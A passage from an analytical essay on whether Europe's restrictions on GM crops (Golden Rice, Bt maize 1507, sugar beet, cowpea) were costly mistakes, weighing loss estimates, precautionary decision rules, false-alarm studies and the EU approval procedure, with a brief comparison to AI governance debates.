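Wesseler and colleagues expected Nigerian farmers to get the cowpea in 2017 if regulators approved it. According to *Opportunities for Orphan Crops*, planting began in June 2021, about four years later. Based on Wesseler and colleagues' estimate of the crop's value, that delay cost about $105 million. But *Opportunities for Orphan Crops* puts the crop's present value for Nigeria at $336 million, less than half their estimate, which lowers the loss to about $50 million at the same discount rate. The two studies also disagree about who benefits. Wesseler and colleagues expected consumers to gain twice as much as producers, whereas *Opportunities for Orphan Crops* assigns more than three quarters of the gain to producers. Its estimate for Ghana ranges from $5.6 million to $125 million, depending on the assumptions.

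So the method gives little more than a reasonable order of magnitude. It also doesn't show how much of a delay regulators caused, because 2017 was a target and developers often miss their targets for other reasons.

The uncertainty becomes much greater when Wesseler and colleagues use stunting to convert lost harvests into lost lives. A stunted child is far too short for its age, usually because of poor nutrition. They count $1,000 in lost productivity for each stunted child and estimate how much the extra food would reduce stunting. One method assumes that stunting falls in proportion to the extra calories. Another, based on earlier research, gives a benefit little more than a quarter as large for Nigeria. With stunting included, they estimate that a one-year delay costs Nigeria between $33 million and $46 million and leads to between 100 and 3,000 deaths.

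By one estimate, adopting GM maize in 2006 could have saved between 440 and 4,000 lives in Kenya. The date comes from the development project's schedule, which the project might have missed even without restrictions. Kenya banned both cultivation and imports in 2012, citing health concerns.

The Ugandan case is weaker. Wesseler and colleagues write that Uganda could have introduced a disease-resistant cooking banana in 2007 and saved between 500 and 5,500 lives over the following decade. But field trials of that banana only began in 2007, and they say in a note that they could not find out what had become of it. Researchers expected to release a different resistant banana in 2020. If no resistant banana was ready during that decade, regulators can't have been keeping one from farmers.

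### Golden Rice

The question of when a crop was ready matters even more for Golden Rice, the most famous example in the debate. Vitamin A deficiency affects more than 125 million children under five, according to *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (Wesseler and Zilberman, 2014). Between 250,000 and 500,000 children go blind from it each year, and more than half of those die within a year. The deficiency also weakens the immune system, making ordinary childhood infections more dangerous.

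Rice plants make beta-carotene, which the human body converts into vitamin A, in their leaves but not in the grain. Scientists inserted two genes that restart production in the grain, which turns yellow. They had a prototype in 1999, and the developers intended to give the seed away. Other remedies for vitamin A deficiency, such as vitamin capsules, fortified food and a more varied diet, had not solved the problem in India, the country covered by Wesseler and Zilberman's calculation.

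Wesseler and Zilberman started from an earlier study of India by Stein and colleagues, which put the burden of vitamin A deficiency at about 2.3 million disability-adjusted life years annually. Each unit is a year of healthy life lost to early death or illness. In the study's pessimistic scenario, Golden Rice would save about 204,000 of these years annually, or 9 per cent of the total. Wesseler and Zilberman assumed India could have introduced the rice in 2002 and estimated the losses from ten years of delay.

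The calculation works the same way as the one for cowpea. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, the rice would have saved about 5.57 million life-years in total, and a ten-year delay reduces that by 1.42 million. Without discounting, the loss is 2.04 million. These figures count life-years, not deaths. About three quarters of the benefit comes from preventing death, blindness and other lasting damage, and the rest from preventing illnesses that people recover from.

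Some of the assumptions make the estimate too low. Wesseler and Zilberman used the pessimistic scenario and left out effects such as stunted growth, for which the causal link was not fully established. But they also replaced the S-curve of adoption with a constant yearly average, which assumes the rice would have saved as many people in 2002 as decades later. The undiscounted 2.04 million is ten years at 204,000. With gradual adoption, fewer people would have benefited in the first decade.

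Wesseler and Zilberman then argued that, since the rice would cost little and save many lives, a government that fails to approve it must believe it has some other, hidden cost. They call this cost the economic power of the opposition and calculate that it had to be at least $1.7 billion, or about $199 million a year, to justify waiting. Their alternative estimates range from $0.63 billion to $1.74 billion, depending on how they treat uncertainty. The inference also requires a finished product in 2002. If India had no usable Golden Rice to approve, we can't infer what its government believed from its failure to approve it.

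People who later cited the number tended to drop these conditions. The Scientific American opinion piece *Golden Rice Opponents Should Be Held Accountable for Health Problems* repeats the figure of 1,424,000 life-years lost and says that, apart from regulatory approval, the rice was ready to start saving millions of lives.

### Why Golden Rice was late

The anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone and the development researcher Dominic Glover dispute that the rice was ready and attribute the delay mainly to breeding. The early rice contained little beta-carotene. Wesseler and Zilberman themselves give a range of 1.6 to 35 micrograms per gram across the forms of Golden Rice, and the richer ones came later. Breeders then had to cross the trait into varieties that Asian farmers wanted to grow. In Philippine field trials, the version they had chosen yielded less than the local varieties, and they later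 switched to another.

Adrian Dubock, who managed the Golden Rice project, and the science writer Ed Regis blame regulation instead. Regis mainly blames the rules that governments adopted for GM organisms, and gives campaigners such as Greenpeace a smaller role than many defenders of the rice do. The difference matters to anyone who uses the precedent, because a protest movement and an approval procedure are separate causes, and repealing the procedure would not end the protests.

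Wesseler and Zilberman (2016), in *Golden Rice*, answered critics of their starting date, 2002. They said they had based it on the expectations of experienced rice breeders and genetic engineers, and that those expectations had failed because of regulation. Regulators separately approve each *event*, meaning each insertion of the genes into the plant's DNA. Breeders could have worked with many events at once and kept the best, but the approval rules made this too expensive, so they had to choose one and cross it into local varieties step by step.

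If this is right, the breeding problems were partly regulatory problems. A team limited to one event loses years if it performs poorly, while a team with ten can drop it and use another. Stone and Glover could be right that the rice performed badly in the field, and Dubock could also be right that the rules slowed recovery. But the argument doesn't justify 2002 as a starting date. Even without special rules, breeders would have needed several years to raise the beta-carotene content and produce good local varieties, and inventors' early forecasts are usually optimistic.

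The result depends heavily on the starting date. If regulation delayed the rice by four years instead of ten in the decade up to 2012, the same formula gives a loss of about 620,000 life-years. If no good variety would have existed before 2012 under any rules, the loss in that decade is zero. Wesseler and Zilberman reasonably describe Golden Rice as a numerical example for their method. But they also conclude that misguided regulation of the rice has caused the loss of millions of healthy life-years, which requires much more confidence in the starting date.

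Farmers in the Philippines began growing Golden Rice after it was approved in July 2021. In April 2024 the Court of Appeals revoked the permit in a case brought by Greenpeace, a farmers' network and others. It ordered planting to stop until the responsible agencies submitted proof of safety and of compliance with the law. That requirement comes close to the strong form of the precautionary principle. Poor breeding can't explain the halt, because farmers already had a variety they could plant.

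Still, the ruling does not support the figure of 1.4 million life-years, which concerns a different country and decade. Wesseler and Zilberman chose India because they expected the deficiency to last longer there, and they acknowledge that the Philippines had already reduced it by other means. The Philippines, the only country that let farmers grow the rice, therefore probably had less to gain from it than India did. They wrote in 2016 that heavy domestic opposition had kept India from considering the rice at all.

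### Europe's losses and Africa's

All the estimates so far suggest that Europe itself lost relatively little food. Hansen and Wingender find no clear effect of GM maize, soybean or rapeseed on yields in rich countries with cool climates, like most of those in Europe. Trade reduced the loss further. After a country approved a GM crop, its net exports of that crop tended to rise, and Hansen and Wingender conclude that much of the surplus went to countries that ban cultivation but allow imports. Europe's imports of GM soy fit this pattern.

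European growers lost the chance to save on pest control. At Brookes's world average of $106 a hectare, each additional million hectares of GM crops would have brought them about $106 million a year. That is a significant sum for the farmers concerned, but small beside the EU's farm output of several hundred billion euros a year. The estimate also leaves out crops that companies might have developed for Europe if they had expected to sell them there, a loss that nobody has measured well.

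The largest claim about Europe is a 2022 estimate that GM crops could have cut greenhouse gas emissions by 33 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year if the EU had adopted them. It comes from Emma Kovak, Dan Blaustein-Rejto and Matin Qaim, who also co-wrote the meta-analysis. *The Environmental Case for Genetically Engineered Crops*, published by the Breakthrough Institute, where Kovak works, compares this saving to the emissions of the EU's most polluting power plant. A news article, *Genetically modified crops could reduce climate impacts*, puts it at about 7.5 per cent of the EU's annual farm emissions. According to the University of Bonn (2022), the analysis covers only GM crops that already exist, so future varieties could save more.

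Most of the 33 million tonnes would come from clearing less land. If European fields yielded more, the EU could import less maize and soybean from Brazil, and farmers there would have less reason to clear forest. The estimate therefore depends on how much GM crops would raise European yields. Klümper and Qaim's farm studies suggest a substantial increase for insect-resistant crops, at least where insects are a serious problem. Hansen and Wingender's national data suggest little or no increase for a country like the United States, and if the same is true of Europe, most of the saving disappears. Hansen and Wingender cite the 33 million tonnes with approval but do not discuss the conflict with their own result.

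Their data on land are also a reason for some caution. Countries that approved GM cotton, maize or rapeseed did not reduce the area of those crops, and the soybean area grew. Hansen and Wingender think the soybean expansion mostly continued an older trend, driven by Chinese demand for animal feed. Farmers may still have cleared less land than they would have without GM crops, but nobody can observe how much they would have cleared.

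Poorer countries had far more to gain in yield, and farming made up a larger share of their economies. If they refused GM crops because of Europe, the precedent is much more serious than Europe's own experience suggests. There is some evidence that they did. Hansen and Wingender report that many African governments banned GM crops partly to protect farm exports to Europe. They also describe a 2012 case in which Mexico permitted GM soybean and then withdrew permission because honey producers feared losing sales to the EU.

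Critics of European policy cite Zambia most often. In 2002, during a severe food shortage in southern Africa, the Zambian government refused American food aid because it contained GM maize. Between two and three million Zambians needed help. President Levy Mwanawasa called the maize poison, although Americans had been eating it for years. His government also worried that farmers would plant the grain and that GM maize would spread into local varieties and endanger exports to Europe. Some neighbouring countries accepted GM maize only after it was milled, so that it could not be planted, but Zambia refused milled maize too.

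Zambia's refusal of the GM maize was dangerous and hard to defend, given that a cheap precaution was available. But European law did not require the refusal, and Europeans themselves were importing GM food and feed. The World Food Programme replaced the maize with other food, and there is no reliable count of deaths caused by the change, so no death toll can be attributed to the EU. The case does show that fear of GM crops could lead a government to turn away food during a hunger crisis, and that access to the European market was one of Zambia's reasons.

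Domestic causes mattered in other countries too. Uganda refused field trials of GM cotton and maize in 2000 because it had no biosafety policy. Wesseler and colleagues explain that several African governments read the Cartagena Protocol, an international treaty on GM organisms, as requiring a national biosafety law before any approval, and that drafting these laws often became a way to delay. They blame the delays on domestic politics, opposition campaigns and uncertainty about the crops. European governments and campaign groups influenced these decisions, but no study discussed here estimates how much.

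### How far the evidence supports the first premise

Of the four harms that ITIF named, the harm to African farmers is the best supported. Farm surveys and national data both show that insect-resistant crops help most in poor, warm countries, and a ban on a profitable seed takes that income away from farmers who would have bought it. The size of the loss depends on how many would have bought it, and scenarios differ widely. In Hansen and Wingender's scenario, farmers adopt GM seed on 80 per cent of the land within ten years, while in Wesseler and colleagues' scenario for Africa, adoption stops at 40 per cent after twenty.

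Restricting GM crops plausibly also raised food prices, because larger harvests make food cheaper, but the main global estimate holds prices fixed and so doesn't measure the size of this effect. The claim about emissions is reasonable for the world as a whole but doubtful for Europe, unless European yields would have risen more than the national data suggest.

Restricting GM crops may have caused thousands of deaths. Wesseler and colleagues' upper estimates are in the thousands for each of Kenya, Uganda and Nigeria, but their lower estimates are in the hundreds, and the Ugandan estimates assume a crop that may never have been ready. The much larger estimate of life-years lost in India depends on the contested date of 2002. These figures are too uncertain to be stated as known deaths caused by regulation, but anyone who treats them as zero has to explain why better harvests would not have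 helped people who were short of food.

The estimates also leave out any harm that the restrictions prevented, such as heavier use of broad-spectrum weedkillers on herbicide-tolerant crops. Klümper and Qaim report that this increase happened in some places. Such harm would probably be small for insect-resistant crops, which reduce spraying, but it could matter more for herbicide-tolerant crops, whose measured benefits are smaller.

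## Whether the caution was a mistake when it was chosen

A fair test of the second premise can use only what European officials could have known in 1999, however much the restrictions cost. People who know how a decision turned out tend to overestimate how predictable the outcome was.

The economist Talbot Page proposed such a test, which the US National Academies describe in a discussion of environmental risk. Under his test, regulators should restrict a product if the probability that it is dangerous, times the harm from allowing a dangerous product, exceeds the probability that it is safe, times the harm from restricting a safe one. If allowing a dangerous product would do nine times as much harm as restricting a safe one, regulators should restrict any product that is more than 10 per cent likely to be dangerous. Page thinks a reasonable doubt may be enough when the possible harm is many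 times greater than the benefit, so regulators need not wait until harm is more likely than not.

### What officials knew in 1998 and 1999

The first cargoes of American GM soy reached European ports in autumn 1996, when European governments had just been through the crisis over BSE, or mad cow disease. British ministers had assured the public for years that beef was safe to eat. Then, on 20 March 1996, they announced that BSE was the most likely cause of a new and fatal brain disease in ten young people. The disease takes years to appear, so forecasts of the eventual deaths ranged from under a hundred to tens of thousands. The British total is 178.

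BSE gave officials good reason to trust assurances of safety less, and to doubt that a few years without visible illness proved much. It was not evidence that GM food was dangerous, because it had nothing to do with genetic engineering.

In August 1998 Árpád Pusztai, a biochemist at the Rowett Institute in Scotland, said on British television that GM potatoes had stunted rats' growth and weakened their immune systems. The potatoes carried a snowdrop gene for a protein that is toxic to insects. Pusztai blamed the insertion of the gene, because rats that ate ordinary potatoes with the same protein mixed in had done better. If he was right, every GM crop was suspect. The Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, reviewed his data and concluded in June 1999 that the experiment was too flawed in design and analysis to support any conclusion.

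No company sold Pusztai's potatoes, and later research did not support his general claim. EU-funded researchers fed rats GM maize for up to two years and found no harm, and the 2016 review by the US National Academies found no sign that approved GM foods were riskier to eat than conventional ones.

The monarch butterfly study was better science. In May 1999 entomologists at Cornell University reported in *Nature* that 44 per cent of monarch caterpillars died within four days when fed milkweed leaves dusted with pollen from Bt maize. None died on leaves with ordinary pollen or no pollen. The experiment showed that the pollen could kill monarchs, but the researchers had not measured the dose, so it did not show how much pollen monarchs would eat in the wild.

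Several teams in the United States and Canada then measured the danger to monarch populations, and in 2001 they concluded that it was negligible. Pollen from the main Bt varieties, including MON810, was barely toxic at the densities they found on milkweed near maize fields. An older variety, Bt176, did harm caterpillars at realistic densities, but it covered under 2 per cent of American maize and was being phased out. The EU had authorised Bt176 in 1997, before the moratorium, and Spanish farmers were growing it.

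The 1999 alarm about Bt pollen was largely false, but GM crops may later have harmed monarchs in a way that the study did not investigate. Farmers who sprayed herbicide on maize and soybean engineered to tolerate it killed most of the milkweed in their fields, and monarch caterpillars eat nothing else. Scientists disagree about how much of the monarch's decline this explains.

Officials also had reassuring evidence. Americans had eaten GM food for three years without any known illness from it, and the EU's own scientific committees had found most of the products before them safe. At a meeting in June 1999, five governments said they would block approvals until the EU adopted new rules on tracing and labelling GM products. Seven others said they would authorise no GM product until it had been shown to have no adverse effect. The EU met the first condition by passing a law, but nobody can fully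 prove that a product has no adverse effect.

By Page's test, a pause was easier to defend than its critics suggest, mainly because an unnecessary one seemed likely to do little harm. European farmers stood to gain little from the crops on offer, and the public could still eat imported products. The chance of serious harm from the crops was low even on the evidence of 1999, but after BSE an official could reasonably have put it well above zero. This calculation leaves out farmers in Africa and Asia, who had more to lose if their governments followed Europe. European officials could have anticipated some of that loss, since they knew that poorer countries exported food to Europe.

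### The value of waiting

Page's test treats the choice as final, but a government can also wait and decide later. Suppose a crop would bring benefits worth 100 in all, 10 of them in the first year. There is a 20 per cent chance that it would do permanent damage worth 300, and a year of research would reveal whether it would. Planting at once has an expected value of 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 40, so it would pass an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Waiting a year loses the first 10 but lets the government cancel the crop if the research finds the danger. Waiting therefore has a higher expected value, 0.8 × 90 = 72.

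This result holds only if the damage is irreversible. If farmers could undo it by no longer planting the crop, the government could allow planting and stop it as soon as damage appeared. The year of waiting must also produce information. If the government learns nothing and farmers plant anyway, the value is 90 − 60 = 30, and the government would have done better not to wait.

Stirling (2016), in *Precaution in the Governance of Technology*, defends precaution on similar grounds. He describes it as taking the time to gather better information and consider other options, and he denies that it has to mean a ban. He also wants officials to apply it to every option, including doing nothing. A pause without any research would not meet his standard, and the arithmetic would not support it either.

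### The sugar beet study

*Biodiversity versus Transgenic Sugar Beet* (Demont, Wesseler and Tollens, 2002) used this reasoning to assess the moratorium as it applied to herbicide-tolerant sugar beet. The crop promised cheaper weed control, but it could pass its tolerance gene to wild relatives and might reduce the variety of wildlife in fields. Justus Wesseler also co-wrote the Golden Rice estimate that critics of precaution often cite.

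They divide the effects into three amounts per hectare. *W* is the net reversible benefit to farmers, *R* the irreversible benefit from less pesticide and fewer tractor passes, and *I* the irreversible cost. An ordinary analysis would release the crop if *W* + *R* exceeds *I*. Demont and colleagues instead calculate the greatest irreversible cost that society should tolerate:

*I* = *R* + *W* / *h*, where *h* = *β* / (*β* − 1).

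The hurdle factor *h* is always above one, so a farmer's reversible gain counts for less than a permanent loss of the same size. The number *β* comes from the theory of financial options, in which the right to act later has a value that people give up when they act now:

*β* = ½ − (*r* − *δ*)/*σ*² + √{[(*r* − *δ*)/*σ*² − ½]² + 2*r*/*σ*²}.

*r* is the risk-free interest rate, *δ* is the rate of return that society gives up by waiting, and *σ* measures how much the farmers' benefit fluctuates from year to year. As *σ* grows, *β* falls towards one and *h* rises. The table uses invented but plausible values of €200 for *W*, €2 for *R*, and 4 per cent for both *r* and *δ*.

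| Yearly fluctuation in the benefit (*σ*) | Hurdle factor (*h*) | Greatest tolerable irreversible cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.42 | €143 per hectare |
| 20% | 2.00 | €102 per hectare |
| 40% | 3.73 | €56 per hectare |

For sugar beet, Demont and colleagues estimated a yearly *W* of €199 per hectare and an *R* of €1.59. They took the fluctuations from farmers' profit margins between 1973 and 1995. Averaging the member states, which they consider the more realistic method, gave an EU hurdle factor of 1.67 and a tolerable cost of €121 per hectare, or €0.69 a year for each EU household. Treating the EU as a single decision-maker gave a hurdle factor of 1.04 and a tolerable cost of €1.10 a year per household. Rounding the second figure, they conclude that the moratorium was correct for sugar beet if the average household valued the possible irreversible damage at about €1 a year or more. The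 pause cost farmers about €169 million a year. The 2004 journal version has the same two headline figures.

The one-euro threshold is low mainly because the benefit is small when divided among roughly 150 million households. The value of waiting lowers it only modestly, since the paper's figures would give about €1.14 per household without any hurdle factor. The figures also exclude the seed companies' profits, which would have raised the threshold.

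Demont and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that the irreversible costs are known and that only the farmers' future benefits are uncertain. The hurdle factor therefore protects society from accepting permanent damage for a gain that later disappears, but it does not measure how little anyone knew about gene transfer to wild beet.

The weak point is the assumption that households would have valued the damage at €1 or more. Demont and colleagues doubt that the figure would have been lower, given how much Europeans said they would pay to avoid GM food. But this counts perceived damage, so mistaken fears of the crop make the moratorium look better. *Irreversible costs and benefits of transgenic crops* (2005), a follow-up on the same crop, gives a range of €50 to €212 per hectare for individual member states and questions whether the *environmental* cost would exceed that. The two results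 are compatible, because the moratorium passes the test if people's fears count in full but may fail it if only real ecological damage counts.

### When a pause outlasts its reasons

The value of waiting shrinks as evidence arrives. In the example above, waiting a year is right only while the chance of permanent damage is above about 5 per cent. If earlier research had already reduced that chance to 2 per cent, planting at once would be worth 94 and waiting only about 88. A government that kept waiting would be making a mistake, even though it was right to wait when the chance was 20 per cent.

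European officials got answers to most of their questions within about five years. The monarch research appeared in 2001, and the new EU rules were fully in force by April 2004. In Britain, seed companies agreed to hold back commercial planting while researchers compared GM and conventional crops in more than 200 fields. The results, published in 2003, showed fewer weeds and weed seeds in GM beet and spring rapeseed than in the conventional crops, which meant less food for insects and birds. GM maize had more weeds and weed seeds than conventional maize. The pause therefore produced evidence that gave some support to caution about herbicide-tolerant beet but none to refusing GM crops in general.

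After 2004, caution became much harder to defend. The developer of 1507, an insect-resistant maize, applied in 2001 to sell it for planting. The European Food Safety Authority gave a favourable opinion in 2005, and in 2013 an EU court ruled that the Commission had unlawfully failed to act on the application. The maize is still not approved for planting. Officials did review the evidence, but member states would not vote for the crop and the Commission would not approve it without their support. A duty to review would therefore have made no difference, but an expiry date on the restriction might have forced a decision.

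Critics of precaution can use this history to attack even the first decision. If officials in 1999 could foresee that a pause would be hard to end, they should have counted the risk that it would become permanent. In the numerical example, planting at once is worth 40. Waiting is worth 72 if the government would lift the pause after good news and nothing if it would not, so waiting is better only if the chance that the government would lift it is above 56 per cent. This seems the best argument that the caution was a mistake from the start. But it depends on a political forecast, and few people in 1999 could have known that the EU would still be growing only one GM crop a quarter of a century later.

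### How often alarms prove false

One crop cannot show that precaution usually fails. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of a 2013 European Environment Agency (EEA) report, Hansen and Tickner tried to count false alarms. The agency's first collection of case histories, announced in *EEA draws key lessons from history on using precaution in policy-making* (2002), included BSE and consisted entirely of missed alarms. Its editors had asked industry for examples of false alarms and received none they considered suitable.

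Hansen and Tickner searched the literature and interviewed experts, and compiled 88 cases that somebody had called needless regulation. They accepted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had actually imposed a measure and later evidence showed with at least "high confidence", meaning 67 per cent or more, that the suspected risk did not exist. Their list divides as follows:

| Their verdict | Cases | Examples |
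|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain, ozone depletion |
| Still undecided | 32 | GM organisms, monarchs and Bt maize, BSE |
| Alarm without regulation | 11 | Measles vaccine and autism |
| Critics defined the risk too narrowly | 7 | Nuclear power |
| One risk traded for another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu vaccination, saccharin labels, food irradiation, southern corn leaf blight |

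The review concludes that false alarms are rare compared with missed hazards and that fear of false alarms is no reason to avoid precaution. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) published the original version as *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, welcomed the attempt to measure the problem but objected that the review's "questionable criteria" treated highly uncertain risks as real.

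The large undecided group is a bigger weakness. If all 32 proved harmless, the number of false alarms would rise from 4 to 36. The coding is also doubtful in places. Hansen and Tickner classify the question about monarchs and Bt pollen as undecided, though research had largely answered it by 2001. They also classify BSE as undecided, though it had killed more than 170 people in Britain by the time the chapter appeared. They acknowledge that other researchers might classify some cases differently.

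The comparison with missed alarms fails however the 88 cases are coded, because they are the ones that critics of regulation chose to complain about, not a sample of all precautionary decisions. For the same reason, 4 out of 88 is not an error rate. The publisher, the EEA, had also taken a side on GM crops. The Nature Institute quotes another passage from the same report, which warns that weak risk standards for these crops could repeat the errors made with asbestos, benzene and BSE.

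*True Warnings and False Alarms*, a Resources article about a book by the sociologist Allan Mazur, describes a better sample, 31 public controversies from 1948 to 1971 that an earlier researcher had collected. Mazur chose old cases so that science would have had time to settle many of them. Warnings from scientists doing conventional work at established institutions proved true more than twice as often as those from officials or citizen campaigners. By that rule of thumb, officials in 1999 were right to take the monarch study seriously, and had less reason to act on results that Pusztai had announced on television before publishing them.

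The review is more useful for understanding hindsight than for estimating how often false alarms occur. Hansen and Tickner think at least two of the four false alarms they identify were reasonable decisions at the time. In 1977 American regulators required warning labels on saccharin because it gave rats bladder cancer. They could not have known that the way it caused cancer in rats would turn out not to apply to humans.

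The other case is swine flu. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at a base in New Jersey caught a virus resembling the one that had killed tens of millions of people in 1918, and one of them died. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people got the vaccine before officials stopped the programme because some recipients developed a rare nerve disease, and the epidemic never came. An adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic, but officials thought it would then reach people too late. The precaution was itself irreversible, since an injection can't be undone. The adviser's plan would have left officials free to vaccinate or not, though they would have responded more slowly if an epidemic had come.

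### The first steam engine

OECD's *The PP and innovation* describes a thought experiment that is difficult for both sides, in which a regulator with today's scientific knowledge must decide whether to approve the first steam engine. Steam power led to industrial growth, far greater material welfare and, in many countries, more political freedom. It also led to global warming, modern warfare and the destruction of wildlife on a new scale. The regulator might well refuse, and most people now would probably regard that as a terrible decision. A regulator in the early 1800s could not have applied Page's test, because they could not have predicted the harms or the benefits, let alone their probabilities.

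The OECD's answer is gradual approval rather than an all-or-nothing choice. The regulator could run small pilots, or authorise the engine and periodically review its effects on health and the environment. This would have worked well for exploding boilers, which kill people near the engine within a few years. Pilots could not have revealed global warming, because a handful of engines has no measurable effect on the climate. Periodic reviews would have found it only after societies had come to depend on coal. So gradual approval limits the damage from mistakes when harm appears early and locally, but offers little protection against harm that builds up slowly across the world.

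### Other lessons from the same history

People concerned with AI also draw different conclusions from the GM case. Grotto (2019), in *Genetically Modified Organisms*, calls it "a precautionary tale for AI governance". His abstract describes a long-awaited, mostly American technology that most scientists and policy elites consider safe, though some commentators warn that careless or malicious uses could cause planet-wide catastrophes. The description fits both technologies, and the parallel is useful for anyone who expects American and European governments to react differently to the same invention. But it works as a warning against excessive fear only if experts agree about AI's safety roughly as they came to agree about GM food, and they do not. In 2023 many leading AI researchers and company heads signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear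 war.

The post *Exploring the Precautionary Principle in AI Development* treats GM crops as an example of precaution, in which people weighed higher yields against worries about long-term effects on health and ecosystems. The GM case could serve as a model for AI only if waiting produced useful evidence and governments then acted on it. Britain's field trials come close to meeting that condition, but the EU's handling of maize 1507 does not.

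Some advocates of slowing AI care less about whether the moratorium was wise than about its value as evidence that public protest can lead governments to hold back a profitable technology against the wishes of large companies. Europe still grows hardly any GM crops, so the restrictions clearly had an effect. The argument assumes that campaigners caused much of the restriction, but their influence is hard to separate from that of BSE. It also assumes that AI is about as easy to resist as GM seed. Sceptics reply that AI companies could spend far more on lobbying and that governments see AI as more vital to their competitiveness than they ever saw GM seed.

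A pause in one region may also be too little for what these advocates want. Farmers elsewhere kept planting more GM crops during Europe's moratorium, so it is no precedent for a worldwide restriction, which is what someone needs if they fear that a single AI system built anywhere could kill everyone. Advocates can admit that the moratorium was an error and still cite it as proof that governments can stop a technology. But they would then have to explain why protest would not stop a harmless, useful AI system just as easily.

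## Which rules caused the losses, and whether AI rules resemble them

The losses from restricting GM crops count against AI rules only if those rules share the features that caused the losses. Some features of the EU's GM law did far more damage than others. Maize 1507, an insect-resistant crop that has been waiting for permission since 2001, went through nearly every stage of the procedure.

### One maize through the EU procedure

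Every application begins with a dossier. *Genetically modified organisms (GMOs) application procedure*, from the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), collects guidance on DNA sequencing, the amount of new protein in the plant, its potential to cause allergies, how much of it people and animals would eat, and 90-day feeding studies in rodents. A company that wants farmers to plant the crop in Europe must also assess its environmental effects and propose a plan to monitor them.

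EFSA then gives a scientific opinion. For maize 1507, the Commission asked whether there was any scientific reason to believe that the crop was likely to harm health or the environment. EFSA answered in 2005 that it would not. Several governments objected, and the Commission kept returning to EFSA with further questions. Weimer and Pisani (2014), in *The EU Adventures of 'Herculex'*, count six opinions in all, the last of them in 2012. (Herculex is the maize's brand name.)

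After a favourable opinion, the Commission drafts an authorisation and the member states vote on it in a committee. They can approve or reject the draft only by a qualified majority, which since November 2014 has meant at least 55 per cent of the governments, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. If neither side reaches that majority, the result is "no opinion", and the Commission can take the draft to an appeal committee of more senior representatives. If the appeal committee also deadlocks, the decision returns to the Commission.

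MON810 passed this stage in 1998, when ten of the fifteen governments voted for it and one voted against. In 2009, by contrast, six governments supported maize 1507, twelve opposed it and seven abstained. Ministers in the Council were due to vote next, but the Commission did not send them the proposal until November 2013, after Pioneer, the maize's developer, had won its case in the General Court (2013).

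In January 2014 the European Parliament (2014) voted 385 to 200 to ask the Council to reject the proposal. When ministers voted in February, nineteen governments opposed the maize, five supported it and four abstained. Nineteen was not a qualified majority, so the Commission was free to approve the crop. Twelve ministers wrote to ask it not to, and the Commission has not approved the crop.

Scientific American's *EU Prepares New Draft GMO Maize Cultivation Approval* attributes the delay of more than a decade to repeated safety assessments. Those assessments explain only part of it, because the Commission held the file for over four years after the 2009 vote. The law does not seem to have required this later delay. In *Reviewing the decision-making process on genetically modified organisms (GMOs)* (2015), the Commission acknowledged that it may not put applications on hold indefinitely. It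 also explained that older voting rules required it to adopt its own proposal if the Council deadlocked. Weimer and Pisani write that those rules still governed maize 1507.

The last stage is the national opt-out that the EU added in 2015. The EU has not authorised any new GM crop for planting since then, even though a government that can keep a crop out of its own fields has less reason to block it for everyone else.

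### Which features did the damage

Requiring approval before release cannot by itself explain the European outcome. American companies also had to satisfy regulators before they sold most GM crops, yet American farmers planted them on tens of millions of hectares. Ludlow, Falck-Zepeda and Smyth write in *Risk-appropriate, science-based innovation regulations are important* that every formal approval process is precautionary by definition, and that what matters is how precautionary it is in practice.

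The votes alone can't explain it either. By 2015 the member states had never reached a qualified majority for or against any GM product under the rules adopted in 2003. Such deadlock is rare in EU committees of this kind, where only 82 of the 1,946 votes held in 2012 ended without an opinion. But the governments deadlocked over GM food and feed as well as over crops for planting, and the Commission usually approved the food and feed. EU Reporter (2023) describes a typical case, in which member states twice failed to reach a majority on several GM maize varieties and the Commission then authorised them for food and feed.

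So the same type of scientific opinion and the same deadlock preceded both outcomes: Europe imported GM maize but grew almost none. The Commission was willing to decide on imports but not on cultivation, probably in large part because the livestock industry depended on imported feed. The most damaging feature of the GM rules was therefore that they kept a product off the market until it was approved and also let the approving body avoid a decision for years.

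Australian politicians also held back a GM crop, a type of rapeseed called canola. The national regulator cleared it as safe in 2003, but most of the states where farmers would have grown it imposed moratoria, mainly because they feared losing export markets. Ludlow and colleagues cite an estimate that the delay cost A$485 million.

Another damaging feature of the EU procedure is that no official ever has to weigh a crop's benefits, such as a farmer's gains, against its risks. EFSA assesses harm. The Commission may consider "other legitimate factors", but it admits these have never let it justify an EU-wide ban on a product that EFSA considers safe. It also says governments' objections usually reflect national concerns and not science. Requiring officials to weigh benefits might not have changed the result for maize 1507, since most of the governments that opposed it would probably have done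 so anyway, but they would have had to say what they were giving up.

Critics also complain that GM restrictions never expire. EU authorisations last ten years, after which the company has to apply for renewal, but a crop that was never authorised stays prohibited without anyone having to renew the prohibition. Renewing the authorisation for MON810 maize has been slow. According to Inf'OGM, a French organisation critical of GM crops, member states will have waited eight years after EFSA's 2019 opinion before they see a proposal. Spanish farmers can keep planting the maize in the meantime, because the old authorisation continues until the EU decides. Delay therefore harms only products that are not already on the market.

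### What approval costs

Most figures for the cost of approval come from companies or studies they paid for. *Compliance costs for regulatory approval of new biotech crops* (Kalaitzandonakes, Alston and Bradford, 2007) used developers' own records to estimate that getting a new type of GM maize approved in its main markets cost roughly $6 million to $15 million. A 2011 survey by the consultancy Phillips McDougall, commissioned by the trade association CropLife International, put the cost of approval at $35.1 million, about a quarter of the $136 million that companies spent on discovering, developing and authorising a trait.

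AgbioInvestor, another consultancy, repeated the survey for CropLife in 2022. The total had fallen to about $115 million, but regulation's share had risen to about 38 per cent, or $43 million. The average time from discovery to sale had risen from about 13 years to 16.5. All these figures cover approvals in several countries, so they measure the cost of being regulated worldwide rather than the cost of European caution. Companies would also have done some of the testing even without a legal requirement, if only to avoid lawsuits.

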